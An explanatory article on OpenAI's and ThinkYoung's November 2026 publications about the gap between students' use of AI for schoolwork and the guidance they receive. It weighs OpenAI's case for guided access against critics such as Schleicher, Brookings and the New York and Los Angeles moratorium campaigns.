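# OpenAI and ThinkYoung on the AI guidance gap in education

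## What OpenAI and ThinkYoung published in November 2026

The AI guidance gap is the difference between the share of students who use AI for schoolwork and the share who have been shown how. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, named it in *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, an announcement of 10 November 2026. OpenAI cited a survey of European teenagers by ThinkYoung, a Brussels think tank on young people, in which 79% of students had used AI for homework or assignments and 47% said someone had shown them how.

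"AI" here means generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026), a review of the evidence on generative AI in education, contrasts it with older systems that mainly classify information, recognise patterns or make predictions. ChatGPT can write a whole paragraph where a spelling checker only flags a word, which is why homework became contentious. The Commission thinks the technology could tutor students individually, support those with special needs and reduce teachers' paperwork. It also lists cheating, over-reliance and privacy as concerns. OpenAI says governments should support teachers and tell students plainly when and how AI can help them learn.

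The gap is the share of students who had used AI for homework minus the share who had received guidance, which comes to 32 percentage points. It isn't necessarily the share who used AI without guidance. Assuming both figures are shares of the whole sample, 32% of the sample used AI without guidance if every student with guidance also used AI. That rises to 53% if the 21% who had not used AI for homework had all received guidance. So between two in five and two in three AI-using students could have been working without guidance. The gap would also be zero in a country where no students used AI and none received guidance.

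### Three documents from two publishers

OpenAI and ThinkYoung published three documents that are easy to confuse. OpenAI posted an announcement on its website and released a 21-page report, *Responsible AI in Education*, with it. ThinkYoung separately published its own report on its survey.

The announcement is short and argumentative. OpenAI opens with the debate around PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and with the OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher. OpenAI interprets that debate as showing that teachers become more important as AI becomes more capable. In *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, a post on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, Park (2026) compared OpenAI's text with the material behind it and found that Schleicher was more guarded, wanting teachers and students to use AI with care until there is more evidence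 that it consistently improves learning.

*Responsible AI in Education* has a foreword by two OpenAI vice-presidents, Tom Duff Gordon (global affairs for Europe, the Middle East and Africa) and Leah Belsky (education). The report contains five priorities for governments, a case study of Estonia, and suggestions for educators and technology partners. According to Park, the authors tried to separate what OpenAI's partners had attempted, what those partners reported back, and what is still uncertain.

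Press coverage confused the first two. Blanco (2026), in *IA en educación*, an article on the blog of the hosting company Donweb, gives the announcement's title to "the report" and then describes the five priorities, which structure the longer document. This confusion matters when assessing what OpenAI disclosed. On the day of publication, EconoTimes' *OpenAI finds gap between students' AI use and school guidance* (2026) pointed out that the company had given no survey dates, sample size or geographic coverage. It also noted that OpenAI called teachers' adoption of AI and the time they reported saving "encouraging" without giving figures for either. Those criticisms are correct about the announcement, but most of the missing details exist elsewhere, and Park found many of them.

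| Missing from the announcement | Where to find it |
| --- | --- |
| Survey dates | ThinkYoung's report: 14 April to 15 May 2026 |
| Student sample | ThinkYoung's report: 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries |
| Teacher sample | ThinkYoung's report and web page: 600 teachers |
| Teachers' use of AI and hours saved | The first-year report of AI Leap, Estonia's national programme for AI in upper secondary schools |
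| Measured gains in student learning | Absent from *Responsible AI in Education* as well |

Sources give two different country counts for the study. ThinkYoung's web page says it covered 12 countries across EMEA, and Blanco repeats that number for students and teachers together. Park explains that the 12 include Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, which were only in the teacher survey, while the student survey was limited to Europe. Both of OpenAI's headline figures therefore describe only European teenagers, although OpenAI published them alongside lessons from its work across EMEA.

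OpenAI also used only a small part of what ThinkYoung collected. ThinkYoung asked students whether their school had clear rules on AI, and what they did with and without a teacher's guidance. Park found those results in ThinkYoung's report but not in OpenAI's. ThinkYoung also held focus groups with students and parents. Its report is the better source for any argument about the survey.

### ThinkYoung, and who paid for the survey

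ThinkYoung describes itself as the first think tank to focus on young people. It is a not-for-profit that conducts surveys, makes documentaries, writes policy proposals and develops educational programmes. On Think Tanks' directory entry, *ThinkYoung AISBL*, dates its founding to 2009, while the Martens Centre's *ThinkYoung [TY]* gives 2007. *ThinkYoung*, a profile on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, lists offices in Brussels, Geneva, Hong Kong and Nairobi and puts the reach of the think tank's projects at more than 800,000 young people.

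ThinkYoung is an advocate as well as a research body, and has been open about that. Its co-founder Andrea Gerosa told European Business Review in 2012 that "as a think-tank we lobby for young people", and added that ThinkYoung had been working with the same partners for four years. Some of its work brings it close to industry. *ThinkYoung*, published by the vaccine makers' trade body Vaccines Europe, describes a coalition of 35 young healthcare professionals that ThinkYoung launched in 2019 to promote prevention and vaccination. The description doesn't include who financed the coalition, and the shared cause doesn't prove that industry paid for it. The standard paragraph that ThinkYoung supplies to directories lists no funders either.

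It is unclear whether OpenAI commissioned or paid for the AI survey. EconoTimes wrote that OpenAI was "citing" ThinkYoung's research, and Blanco stressed that the study was not OpenAI's own. Companies often fund surveys that another organisation designs and publishes, so both descriptions could be accurate whether OpenAI paid for all of it or none. ThinkYoung's own report is the natural place to look for a sponsor.

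A sponsor who had a say in the questionnaire could have shaped the result through the choice of questions, without changing any of the numbers. Asking students whether anyone showed them how to use AI can reveal a shortage of guidance, but not whether they remember less of the work they handed in, because that requires testing their recall.

### Education for Countries

Much of *Responsible AI in Education* draws on Education for Countries, OpenAI's programme for working with governments on schooling. The programme is older than the report. When Park wrote on 11 November, OpenAI already had a page about the programme's "next phase". OpenAI's November announcement gave Estonia, Slovakia, Greece and Italy as examples of partner countries.

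According to EconoTimes, OpenAI gave its partnerships three aims: equal access to advanced AI tools, jointly developed courses that teach people to understand and use AI, and continuing evaluation. The partners adapt these to their own languages, curricula and institutions. Because OpenAI supplies ChatGPT, a single agreement can cover the product, the lessons about it, and the evaluation of both. This combination is unusual, since a publisher that sells textbooks to a ministry does not normally help design lessons on whether to trust textbooks.

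OpenAI called the national experiences early lessons and told readers to interpret them within the limits of each country's circumstances and partnership arrangements. It said that only evaluation over time can show whether AI improves knowledge, independent thinking and memory. For that work it is assembling the OpenAI Learning Lab, a network of researchers, educators and developers. In the newsletter *A consequential moment for AI and education*, OpenAI described the Lab's purpose as asking shared questions and developing common measures. Members also get hands-on training and access to OpenAI's technical teams. OpenAI has accepted a responsibility to learn from findings that go against its assumptions, but a network that it convenes is not the same as an outside evaluation.

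### The terms of the argument

Both sides of the debate rely on a few terms, and people who agree on the facts can still misunderstand each other when they use those terms loosely.

**AI literacy** means knowing how AI systems work, where they fail, and when and how to use them responsibly. For example, a chatbot might give a student writing an essay on the causes of the First World War a dated quotation from a German general. A student with AI literacy knows that chatbots can invent quotations, and looks it up before using it. The student also knows whether the teacher allows chatbots for this essay. *A Strong and Safe Start with AI* (2025), OpenAI's policy blueprint on teenagers, ties this kind of knowledge to education that equips parents and teachers to guide them.

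People can receive guidance on using AI without becoming AI literate. A teacher can spend ten minutes showing a class how to phrase a request, and the students may still have no idea why the answers are sometimes false. OpenAI described this gap between use and understanding in *Partnering with CodeAI to prepare the first AI generation* (2026), citing a survey in which only 16% of high school leaders reported that all their students were learning the technical knowledge to understand AI. That figure measures something different from the 47%.

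**Cognitive offloading** means using a tool to do the mental work that an exercise was meant to make the student do. Whether something counts depends on the purpose of the exercise. Using a calculator is offloading in a lesson on long division, but in a physics lesson it just saves time on arithmetic that students aren't there to practise. A student who asks a chatbot to outline the war essay has offloaded the main task if the teacher set the essay as practice in building an argument.

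Many students who use AI for schoolwork offload some of it and also use AI to support their own work. Zimmermann, in *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens*, reported on a survey of 1,017 American teenagers by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Among those who used AI for schoolwork, 63% used it to get an answer and 77% used it for help short of an answer, such as brainstorming or checking their work. The two shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of these students did both. Common Sense Media emphasized the students who used AI to get answers in *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026).

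**Independent learning**, a phrase in the subtitle of OpenAI's announcement, is learning in which students do the thinking themselves and can later perform without the tool. They can still use AI along the way. A student might draft an essay alone, ask the chatbot for the strongest objection, rewrite the weak paragraph, and defend the argument in class a week later without AI, which tests whether the learning was independent. The European Commission similarly distinguishes students who engage constructively with AI output from those who take it at face value.

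The last distinction is between an **adoption measure** and a **learning outcome**. An adoption measure tracks accounts, use or satisfaction. For example, a head teacher might report that 90% of students have activated their accounts and that most of them like the app, but those figures would be just as high if nobody had learned anything. A learning outcome is a measured change in what students know or can do, ideally tested without AI. To measure one, the head teacher could give the app to some classes and not others, then set them all the same test without AI.

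Homework marks look like a measure of learning, but they can rise simply because the chatbot writes well. In *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026), the European Commission warned that better performance with AI does not necessarily mean better learning. OpenAI accepts the general point. According to Park, *Responsible AI in Education* rules out account activations, usage and satisfaction as evidence of learning. By that standard, the 79% measures adoption, and the 47% is the share of students who received some guidance, whatever its quality.

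In *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes*, OpenAI reported promising gains from study mode, a ChatGPT setting meant for learning. It also argued that most research relies on narrow signals such as test scores and misses how a learner progresses over time. That is a fair criticism of a single exam, because a student who does well in June but has forgotten the material by September would still count as a success. A second test in September, again without the chatbot, would fix this.

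## OpenAI's case for combining access to AI with guidance

Because OpenAI doesn't count usage as evidence of learning, its case for AI in schools can't rest on how many students use ChatGPT. It rests on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Students already use AI for schoolwork.
2. Without guidance, some will let it do thinking that they needed to do themselves.
3. Teachers know their students and subjects, so they are the best people to guide that use.
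4. Governments should therefore provide AI tools, teacher training and clear rules together, and measure the results.

There is good data, including ThinkYoung's 79%, showing that students already use AI. According to OpenAI's own records, published in its back-to-school report *Learning Never Stops* (2026), people in the United States send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and traffic climbs on Sunday evenings. Outside OpenAI, Amy Loyd, who runs the American education group All4Ed, argued in Axios' *AI's education explosion leaves teachers in the dark* (2026) that students are going to use AI anyway, so what matters is how well schools support their teachers.

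These numbers reflect what students do under today's rules, so they don't show that students would keep using AI whatever schools did. A school that had students write their essays in supervised lessons, for example, would presumably see less AI use in those essays.

To support its claim about lost thinking, OpenAI cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Unrestricted AI improved their work during maths practice but lowered their scores by 17% on a later test without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the loss. OpenAI concludes that "whoever does the work does the learning". I think this trial is the best evidence in OpenAI's case, but it supports a slightly different claim from the one about the guidance gap, because the guidance was part of the software. Lessons from a teacher on how to use AI may help much less than a chatbot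 that doesn't give students the answer.

OpenAI can't tell from its own records how much thinking students give up. It found up to 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week, across all ages, in which people tested themselves. The learner attempted an answer in 58% of these, and 63% included answer-checking. These percentages cover only conversations OpenAI had already identified as self-testing, where you'd expect people to attempt answers. OpenAI concedes that its wider analysis of homework messages doesn't establish how often students are practising and how often they want a quick answer. It also calls the evidence on AI and learning "early and mixed", and accepts that using a general-purpose chatbot is not in itself a teaching method.

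### Why better AI might make teachers more important

OpenAI claims that teachers matter more as AI gets more capable. This is surprising because a chatbot that explains algebra well would seem to compete with algebra teachers.

Homework is one example of how the claim could be true. Teachers can often spot an essay written by a bad chatbot, and it gets a bad mark, but when a good chatbot writes the essay, it gets a good mark and the teacher learns almost nothing about the student. So the teacher has to decide which parts of the work students must do alone, and then check that they did, perhaps by asking about the essay in class. OpenAI also argues more broadly that once knowledge is easy to get, schools have to ask which skills will still help people thrive, and that they need teachers' judgement to act on the answer.

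OpenAI also argues that AI can save teachers time. In its back-to-school report, Pam Wilson, an elementary music teacher in Virginia, points out that AI can't help a small child hold a mallet correctly, but it can take over some of the paperwork that keeps her from doing so. Ava Morton, who teaches eighth grade in Georgia, estimates that ChatGPT saves her at least five hours of planning a week, mostly on adapting texts for students with dyslexia, ADHD and other needs. Both are the teachers' own accounts, and OpenAI chose which teachers to profile.

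None of this tests the claim, which would require comparing how much a good teacher adds when students have a weak AI system and when they have a strong one. Blanco calls the claim a reasonable hypothesis but the hardest one in OpenAI's text to verify, which seems right to me. One study OpenAI cites is in some tension with it. In that randomised study at Harvard, students who worked with a purpose-built AI physics tutor had a median gain, measured straight afterwards, more than double that of students taught by active learning in class. Somebody with teaching expertise had to design the tutor, so the result is compatible with expertise becoming more valuable, but it doesn't show that the expert has to be in the room. Schleicher, whose PISA article OpenAI cites in support, is also more cautious about AI than the company is.

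### Why access as well as guidance

A government could accept that students already use AI and that teachers should guide them, then train its teachers and publish clear rules without buying access to AI. OpenAI needs another premise to argue for access as well as guidance, and the one it relies on most is fairness.

Doreen Mayrell teaches college algebra to high-school students in Texas. Some of them have parents who can explain fractions or pay a tutor, while others work or look after younger siblings after school. She builds custom versions of ChatGPT around her own notes and worked examples and releases each lesson about a week early, so that students can go through it whenever they have time. OpenAI presents this as the sort of individual help that only some families could previously afford. It also counted about 575,000 messages in 2026 in which people used ChatGPT to translate communication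 with parents and families, which can help when a parent can't read the school's letters.

OpenAI supports the argument with research on tutoring and inequality. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom described exceptional gains from one-to-one tutoring combined with mastery learning, and a later review of 89 randomised studies found that tutoring led to consistent gains in reading and maths. In the 2022 round of PISA, 47% of disadvantaged students across OECD countries fell below basic proficiency in maths, compared with 14% of advantaged students.

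This evidence establishes that the problem is serious and that tutors help. But the tutors in those studies were people, and the students took that PISA test before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the evidence doesn't show whether a chatbot can stand in for a missing tutor. The closest OpenAI comes to direct evidence is a World Bank trial in Nigeria, where six weeks of teacher-guided tutoring with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, raised students' scores. The test covered digital skills and knowledge of AI as well as English, so part of the gain may have come from learning about the tool.

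Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) give the fairness argument conditional support in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review of research on schools. They think AI could narrow achievement gaps if it gives students well-designed individual help or helps less experienced teachers. They add that this depends on whether poorer school districts can afford tools made for education, which is a reason for public provision. They also found that the studies able to show cause and effect had largely not examined equity. Equal access could even widen the gap if students who already get help at home also get more out of the chatbot.

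OpenAI would reply that this is why access has to come with teaching. Its *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) compares AI with the spread of literacy in the mid-twentieth century, which needed both printed texts and trained teachers. The comparison works well for the point about teachers, but less well for the risk that students will do less of their own thinking, because a printed book can't do their homework for them.

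School programmes cannot reach some young people. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a £1 million donation to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to help up to 25,000 people build AI skills for work over 18 months. People not in education, employment or training will have priority. If the Trust reaches all 25,000, the donation comes to £40 per person.

### The five priorities for governments

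In *Responsible AI in Education*, OpenAI turns the argument into five priorities. Each priority has a chapter with background, examples from particular countries and a list of recommendations. Park's account is the most detailed outside the report itself.

OpenAI first asks governments to set national learning goals that state which educational questions they want to answer with AI, who is responsible, and what the evidence has not yet confirmed. By this standard, "more 15-year-olds will be able to write an argument unaided" would be a better goal than "every student will have an account." OpenAI expects such goals to give schools a shared purpose, direct money to educational priorities, and help the public hold officials accountable. It wants governments to draw up the goals with school leaders, educators and families, decide who gives guidance and who fixes practical problems, and plan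 teacher training and evaluation together. It cites Estonia's AI Leap and Greece's national rules for AI in secondary schools as examples.

The chapter opens by quoting Kristina Kallas, Estonia's education minister, who told *The Wall Street Journal*, "not doing anything, that's the worst option". This is a judgement, and a government has options between doing nothing and running a national programme, such as trying the tools in thirty schools first.

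OpenAI next argues for adoption led by educators. It reasons that teachers know their students, subjects and classrooms best, so they should decide what AI is used for. A government that agrees would name someone to lead the work nationally and someone in every school, protect time for teachers to learn, and pay for training that continues after the first workshop. The protected time is probably the most expensive of these, but without it teachers may have to work out the policy in their evenings. OpenAI points to Estonia's learning communities, where teachers learn from each other.

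The third priority is partnerships that fit local needs. OpenAI advises governments to write the public purpose into the agreement and to count the full cost when they buy. For a ministry, that would include training hours, devices, technical support and the cost of eventually switching suppliers, as well as the licences, which OpenAI itself sells. The advice is useful because a low first-year price can look like a bargain if the ministry leaves out the other costs. OpenAI's example is the Slovak education ministry's work with the IT company Aricoma.

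OpenAI asks governments to protect human agency, which in a classroom means that students and teachers keep making their own judgements. Its main recommendation is to teach AI literacy as well as provide access, as Malta does with its AIforAll course. Without lessons, students may believe whatever the chatbot tells them, but they also need an account to practise what they learn.

Finally, OpenAI recommends independent evaluation studies that a supplier can't refuse, and wants governments to measure adoption separately from learning outcomes. It cites Stanford's evidence review and research from Bocconi University in Milan.

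OpenAI has not always distinguished adoption from impact. The standard in the November report is stricter and better than the one in OpenAI's May 2026 post on Education for Countries, which listed "concrete signals of positive impact" from its partners (OpenAI, 2026). In Kazakhstan, more than 84,000 educators had finished training, nine in ten of those surveyed found ChatGPT Edu (the version for schools and universities) useful for work, and 44,000 active users had sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. The prompt count, about 34 per user, measures adoption, as does the figure for Jordan, where over a million students had used an AI assistant called Siraj.

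As I understand it, OpenAI thinks governments should act on the first four priorities before they have results from the fifth because no one can learn what AI does in real classrooms without putting it in some. Its May post describes deployments that begin as research partnerships. The leading example is Estonia, where ChatGPT Edu reaches more than 20,000 students and the University of Tartu and Stanford are studying the effects with OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in its summer report that learning outcomes there had not yet been established. Deploying AI to learn its effects is a respectable approach as long as some comparable students go without it for a while, because it's hard to tell what the tool changed if everyone gets it at once.

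### What OpenAI asks of teachers and suppliers

OpenAI's publications from earlier in 2026 give a concrete picture of what it wants from teachers and suppliers.

OpenAI's example for teachers is Casey Cuny, who teaches English at Valencia High School in California. OpenAI describes an exercise in which a student picks a subject, such as a football team or a Radiohead album, and ChatGPT supplies a claim and a piece of evidence. The student then has to connect them with reasoning, using an analogy or a rhetorical question, which Cuny has taught. His rule is that humans draft, AI gives feedback and humans finish. His students did this exercise four times over a fortnight, and their marks in the district's writing test were then 23% higher than the average for the school. OpenAI says the comparison doesn't establish that AI caused the result. Cuny was California's Teacher of the Year in 2024,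 so his classes might well have beaten the average anyway.

OpenAI also wants students to hear the same message about AI from every adult at school. A school district in Illinois trained its teachers, librarians, athletic trainers, hall monitors and bus drivers to use ChatGPT. At its 2026 workshops for American educators, OpenAI found that participants made the most progress when they began with a familiar problem, had time to experiment and worked beside mentors and colleagues. In early survey results, 96% of participants planned to apply what they had learned within 30 days, but OpenAI doesn't report how many did.

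OpenAI asks suppliers, including itself, to turn safeguards on by default, because it thinks the responsibility for safety shouldn't fall mainly on parents or young people. The priorities on partnerships and evaluation also require suppliers to accept studies they have no power to stop and purchase decisions based on the full cost. Park suggests that developers of educational AI start with the chapter on evaluation.

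### Products that hold back the answer

OpenAI has tried to build some of the guidance into ChatGPT. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users to this version if they give an age in that range or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

*A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*, Weldon's article for the education news site EdSurge, describes how the learning features work. Study Mode replies with guiding questions and takes the student through the material in steps. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT shows a homework reminder that redirects them to Study Mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default. ChatGPT also offers quizzes and visual explanations.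 In October, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* announced flashcards, more quizzes and a planner for college applications.

None of the features Weldon lists gives teachers any control, which is odd given OpenAI's view that teachers should guide students' use of AI. Mayrell's custom versions of ChatGPT fit that view better, because she decides what they contain.

Weldon asked two people to try the product. Laura Yeager, an elementary school principal in Oklahoma, requested a study guide to *Of Mice and Men*. ChatGPT prompted her to think about the characters' relationships and what certain events meant instead of writing the guide for her, and she approved. She also saw value in it for students whose parents are at work or don't know the material. Annie, an 11th grader in Alabama, used Study Mode for Spanish, which nobody in her family speaks. It began with basic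 verb conjugation to find her level, then moved on to harder material and practice problems. She liked being able to make mistakes without feeling intimidated.

Annie complained that ChatGPT seemed to stop following her instructions on how to teach her. In long conversations, its replies got shorter or drifted from the format she wanted. This flaw is more serious in a tutor than in a search tool, because a student stuck on something hard is likely to be deep into a conversation.

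Yeager also had broader objections to the product. She thought it puts a heavy burden on parents and teachers, who have to understand it at least as well as the teenagers do, and she suspected that OpenAI had built it partly to reduce its own liability. She also thought that students who want to plagiarise will still do so by using one of the many other AI programs.

Yeager told Weldon that she wouldn't use ChatGPT if she were still teaching. She thinks students need to hear another person work through a difficult idea aloud, and to find out that they can do hard things without a computer program. She agrees with OpenAI that the teacher matters most, but she sees that as a reason to leave ChatGPT out of the lesson.

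## The case for caution and for keeping AI out of classrooms

Yeager would keep ChatGPT out of her own lessons. Other critics want rules for whole school systems but disagree about how strict they should be. Some would allow AI in schools once there is good evidence for it, trained teachers to supervise it, and tested safeguards. Others want a ban, or a moratorium (a temporary ban), at least for younger children. The two groups share many worries, and campaigners for a moratorium sometimes quote researchers who didn't call for one.

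### Evidence, training and safeguards first

Andreas Schleicher is probably the best-known advocate of setting conditions on AI use in schools. He runs PISA, which he calls the world's most influential measure of educational performance in *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026). In the article that OpenAI cites, he reported that 15-year-olds who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science, on average, than those who didn't. According to Park's summary in *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, Schleicher warned that this doesn't show chatbots caused the difference. He recommended that schools get guidance on when and how to use AI, that teachers get training, and that everyone be careful until there is more evidence of consistent gains.

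He is cautious because he believes people learn by struggling with new material, not by consuming content, just as nobody gets fit by watching sport. On this view, AI should be a "scaffold, not a crutch", a phrase quoted in The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). For example, AI could give a student stuck on a geometry proof a hint about which triangle to look at instead of the finished proof.

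The same chatbot can supply either one, depending on what the student types, so a ministry can't use this principle alone to decide what to buy. The OECD's *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026) offers more practical advice. It recommends that governments prefer tools designed for teaching, develop them with teachers and students, and test them in rigorous trials. ChatGPT with Study Mode only partly fits that description, because it is a teaching mode inside a general-purpose product.

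In *Designing safe AI systems for education*, Schleicher lists ways AI can help teachers, from preparing lessons to drafting feedback and routine reports, and calls for data protection and age-appropriate guardrails. But he told Euronews (2026) that AI was "hollowing out" young people's capabilities, which is far more negative in tone than OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI summed up the debate around Schleicher as a lesson about the growing importance of teachers, and concluded that education systems should prioritize giving teachers AI skills and confidence. Schleicher also wants trained teachers, but the summary omits his view that students' use should stay limited until trials have found consistent gains. A minister who read only OpenAI's version could train teachers and give every student an account in the same year.

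One weakness of his advice is that, at least in Park's account, he doesn't set a threshold. A government could be satisfied after one good trial or wait forever, depending on how eager it is.

The PISA results give another reason to put foundations first. Between 2018 and 2025, reading scores across the OECD fell by 25 points, which the OECD equates to more than a year of learning. The declining skills include telling fact from opinion and evaluating information critically, according to the OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026). Students need those skills to notice when a chatbot is wrong, so AI literacy lessons may do little for students who can't yet judge an ordinary paragraph. The decline is weak evidence that AI does harm, though, because the period starts more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

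Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reached a gloomier conclusion than Schleicher's in *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (2026). They ran a "premortem", in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. They consulted more than 500 students, teachers, parents, education leaders and technologists in 50 countries and reviewed more than 400 studies, according to a passage that Class Size Matters (2026), a New York group that campaigns for smaller classes, quoted in a letter to the city's mayor.

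The Brookings researchers concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweigh its benefits. They argued that the risks differ in kind from the benefits, because AI can damage the abilities children need to benefit from it. For example, a student who never learns to follow a long argument won't get much from a chatbot's clear explanation of one.

This is an expert judgement, and nobody has measured the balance of risks and benefits. A premortem is a good way to find how a project could fail, but not to estimate how often each failure will happen. The 500 consultations are also not a representative sample. The argument about foundations is more persuasive than the number of consultations, and it applies most strongly to young children, who have the most foundations still to build.

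The researchers grouped their remedies under three headings: prosper, prepare and protect. They want schools to rely less on tasks that students complete just to hand something in, and to use AI that teaches instead of supplying answers. They want teachers, students and families to learn what AI can and can't do, and they want governments and companies to protect children's privacy and development. Most of this assumes that schools will use AI, but Class Size Matters cited the report when it asked for an immediate pause. There is some logic to a pause, because if the risks outweigh the benefits today, those who want students to keep using AI while adults fix it have to explain why.

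### Safeguards, unions and school leaders

OpenAI agrees that companies should turn safeguards on by default, but a default setting protects students only if it works. *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026) covered researchers who found that ChatGPT failed to report unsafe interactions to parents promptly. That was in October, about seven weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The finding supports the demand that someone other than the supplier test a safeguard before schools rely on it, though it doesn't bear on whether Study Mode teaches well.

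The American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, has written its conditions into a contract. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* describes a rider with ten principles that school districts can add to existing agreements with a supplier. A supplier that signs can't train AI models on data from students or teachers, can't offer companion chatbots designed to create emotional attachment, and must report a data breach within 72 hours. If the supplier breaks the terms, a district can end the contract and seek damages. Microsoft agreed to the rider in September 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, adopted the standards later.

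A contract like this is much better than a promise, because a school can enforce it. But by December only about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest to Microsoft. The terms Keierleber lists concern data, attachment and remedies, so a supplier could obey all of them and still sell a product that left students worse at maths. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who campaigns for a moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they did too little about learning and well-being.

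Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, is also sceptical. It discusses the PISA results under the heading "False friends: AI and technology", but accepts that the relationship between digital tools and performance depends on how students use them. Its position therefore allows for good uses, and is closer to Schleicher's than to that of the campaigners for a ban.

School leaders in England have asked for help with AI. Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026) covers evidence to the House of Commons education committee that they are struggling to respond to its rapid growth. OpenAI can accept this part of the case for caution most easily, since it also wants governments to publish clear rules. The evidence also suggests that the shortage of guidance starts above the classroom, because teachers can't pass on rules that their school doesn't have.

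### The campaigns to keep AI out

Clancy became alarmed when her son, then in fourth grade, told her that his classroom was phasing out physical books in favour of AI reading assessments. In 2025 she joined other parents to demand a moratorium on generative AI in New York City's schools, the largest school district in the country. In the campaign's petition to the mayor, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson argued that the city was expanding its use of AI without rigorous protections, despite growing evidence of harm to privacy, creativity and critical thinking. Haimson also objected to AI's effect on the environment.

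New York City's education department issued guidance on AI in spring 2026, but this did not satisfy the campaigners, because they objected to the use of AI itself. Several weeks later they rallied at City Hall and delivered the petition, which by then had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall* (2026).

On 2 September, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from 2-K, a programme for two-year-olds, to eighth grade, when most students are 13 or 14. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of those in the city's public schools, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High schools may still use generative AI in limited ways.

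Los Angeles, the second-largest district, went further within hours, imposing a moratorium on AI use by students of all ages on school devices. Education Week (2026) reported that parents who came to a school board meeting to demand a moratorium learned that one was already in place. Someone at the meeting expressed discomfort that the decision hadn't really come from the board. In Chicago, school board candidates were lining up to sign a pledge on AI, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

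The most ambitious proposal comes from Fairplay, a child advocacy group in Boston. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Fairplay leads a coalition of more than 250 experts and organisations that wants a five-year pause in the United States and Canada. Fairplay also wants a permanent ban on any product that fails safety testing during the pause.

| Proposal or policy | What it covers | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
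| New York petition | Generative AI in the city's public schools | Two years |
| Fairplay coalition | All generative AI products for students, from pre-kindergarten to grade 12, in the US and Canada | Five years |
| New York City policy | Generative AI for students from 2-K to eighth grade | 2026–27 school year |
| Los Angeles policy | AI on school devices, for students of all ages | 2026–27 school year |

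Most of the children under New York's moratorium are too young for ChatGPT for Teens, which starts at 13, and for ThinkYoung's survey, which covered students aged 13 to 19. OpenAI could accept New York's rule for everyone under 13 without weakening its argument much. The Los Angeles moratorium conflicts more directly with OpenAI's case because it covers the teenagers whom OpenAI wants schools to guide.

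The New York moratorium may also not cover some of what parents dislike. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* tells families that the restrictions apply only to generative AI. If the reading assessments that alarmed Clancy score answers without generating anything, schools could keep using them.

### Why campaigners want a pause

Mamdani said that children need to wrestle with hard problems on their own (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). He compared AI to a kitchen, where a six-year-old is too young to slice an onion or use a stove safely, and contrasted that child with a 16-year-old.

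The argument about practice is strongest for the youngest children. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a document saves time on something she can already do. A nine-year-old who does the same misses the practice in deciding which sentence matters, which was the purpose of the exercise. At that age nearly every task is practice in something basic, so a chatbot could take over very little without harm. The kitchen comparison is less helpful to the mayor, because most people learn to cook beside an adult some years before they can do it alone, and OpenAI could use the same comparison to argue for supervised use.

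Campaigners also worry about children's relationships with teachers. Mamdani wants students to build those relationships and to develop skills alongside their peers. Education International cites a PISA finding that students who don't use chatbots for schoolwork are more likely to report seeking help. A child who gets every answer from a chatbot may stop asking her teacher for help, so the teacher doesn't find out what she is stuck on. But the causation could also run the other way, with shy students turning to chatbots because they already found it hard to ask.

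On privacy, the campaigners fear that schools have less control than they think. Google, the leading supplier of education technology to American schools, told districts that they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. Los Angeles had disabled the AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices. In early December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate, Keierleber reported. If a school has to accept AI to keep a search engine, its consent doesn't mean much. The dispute also shows how hard it is to enforce a moratorium when suppliers put AI into products that schools already use.

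Avilés and Clancy (2026) also object to the spending. Alexa Avilés, a member of the New York City Council, and Clancy accuse the education department of giving tens of millions of taxpayer dollars to big technology companies while ignoring parents. This objection would apply even if test results were good, since a city could spend the same money on teachers. Its strength depends on what those teachers would achieve for the same money.

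Mamdani also said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits students in elementary and middle school, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. Sponsorship is a reason to check a study's design carefully, but not to reject all sponsored work. But he has a point about age. The trials in OpenAI's case involved high-school students in Turkey, secondary-school students in Nigeria and undergraduates at Harvard, so they provide little evidence about eight-year-olds.

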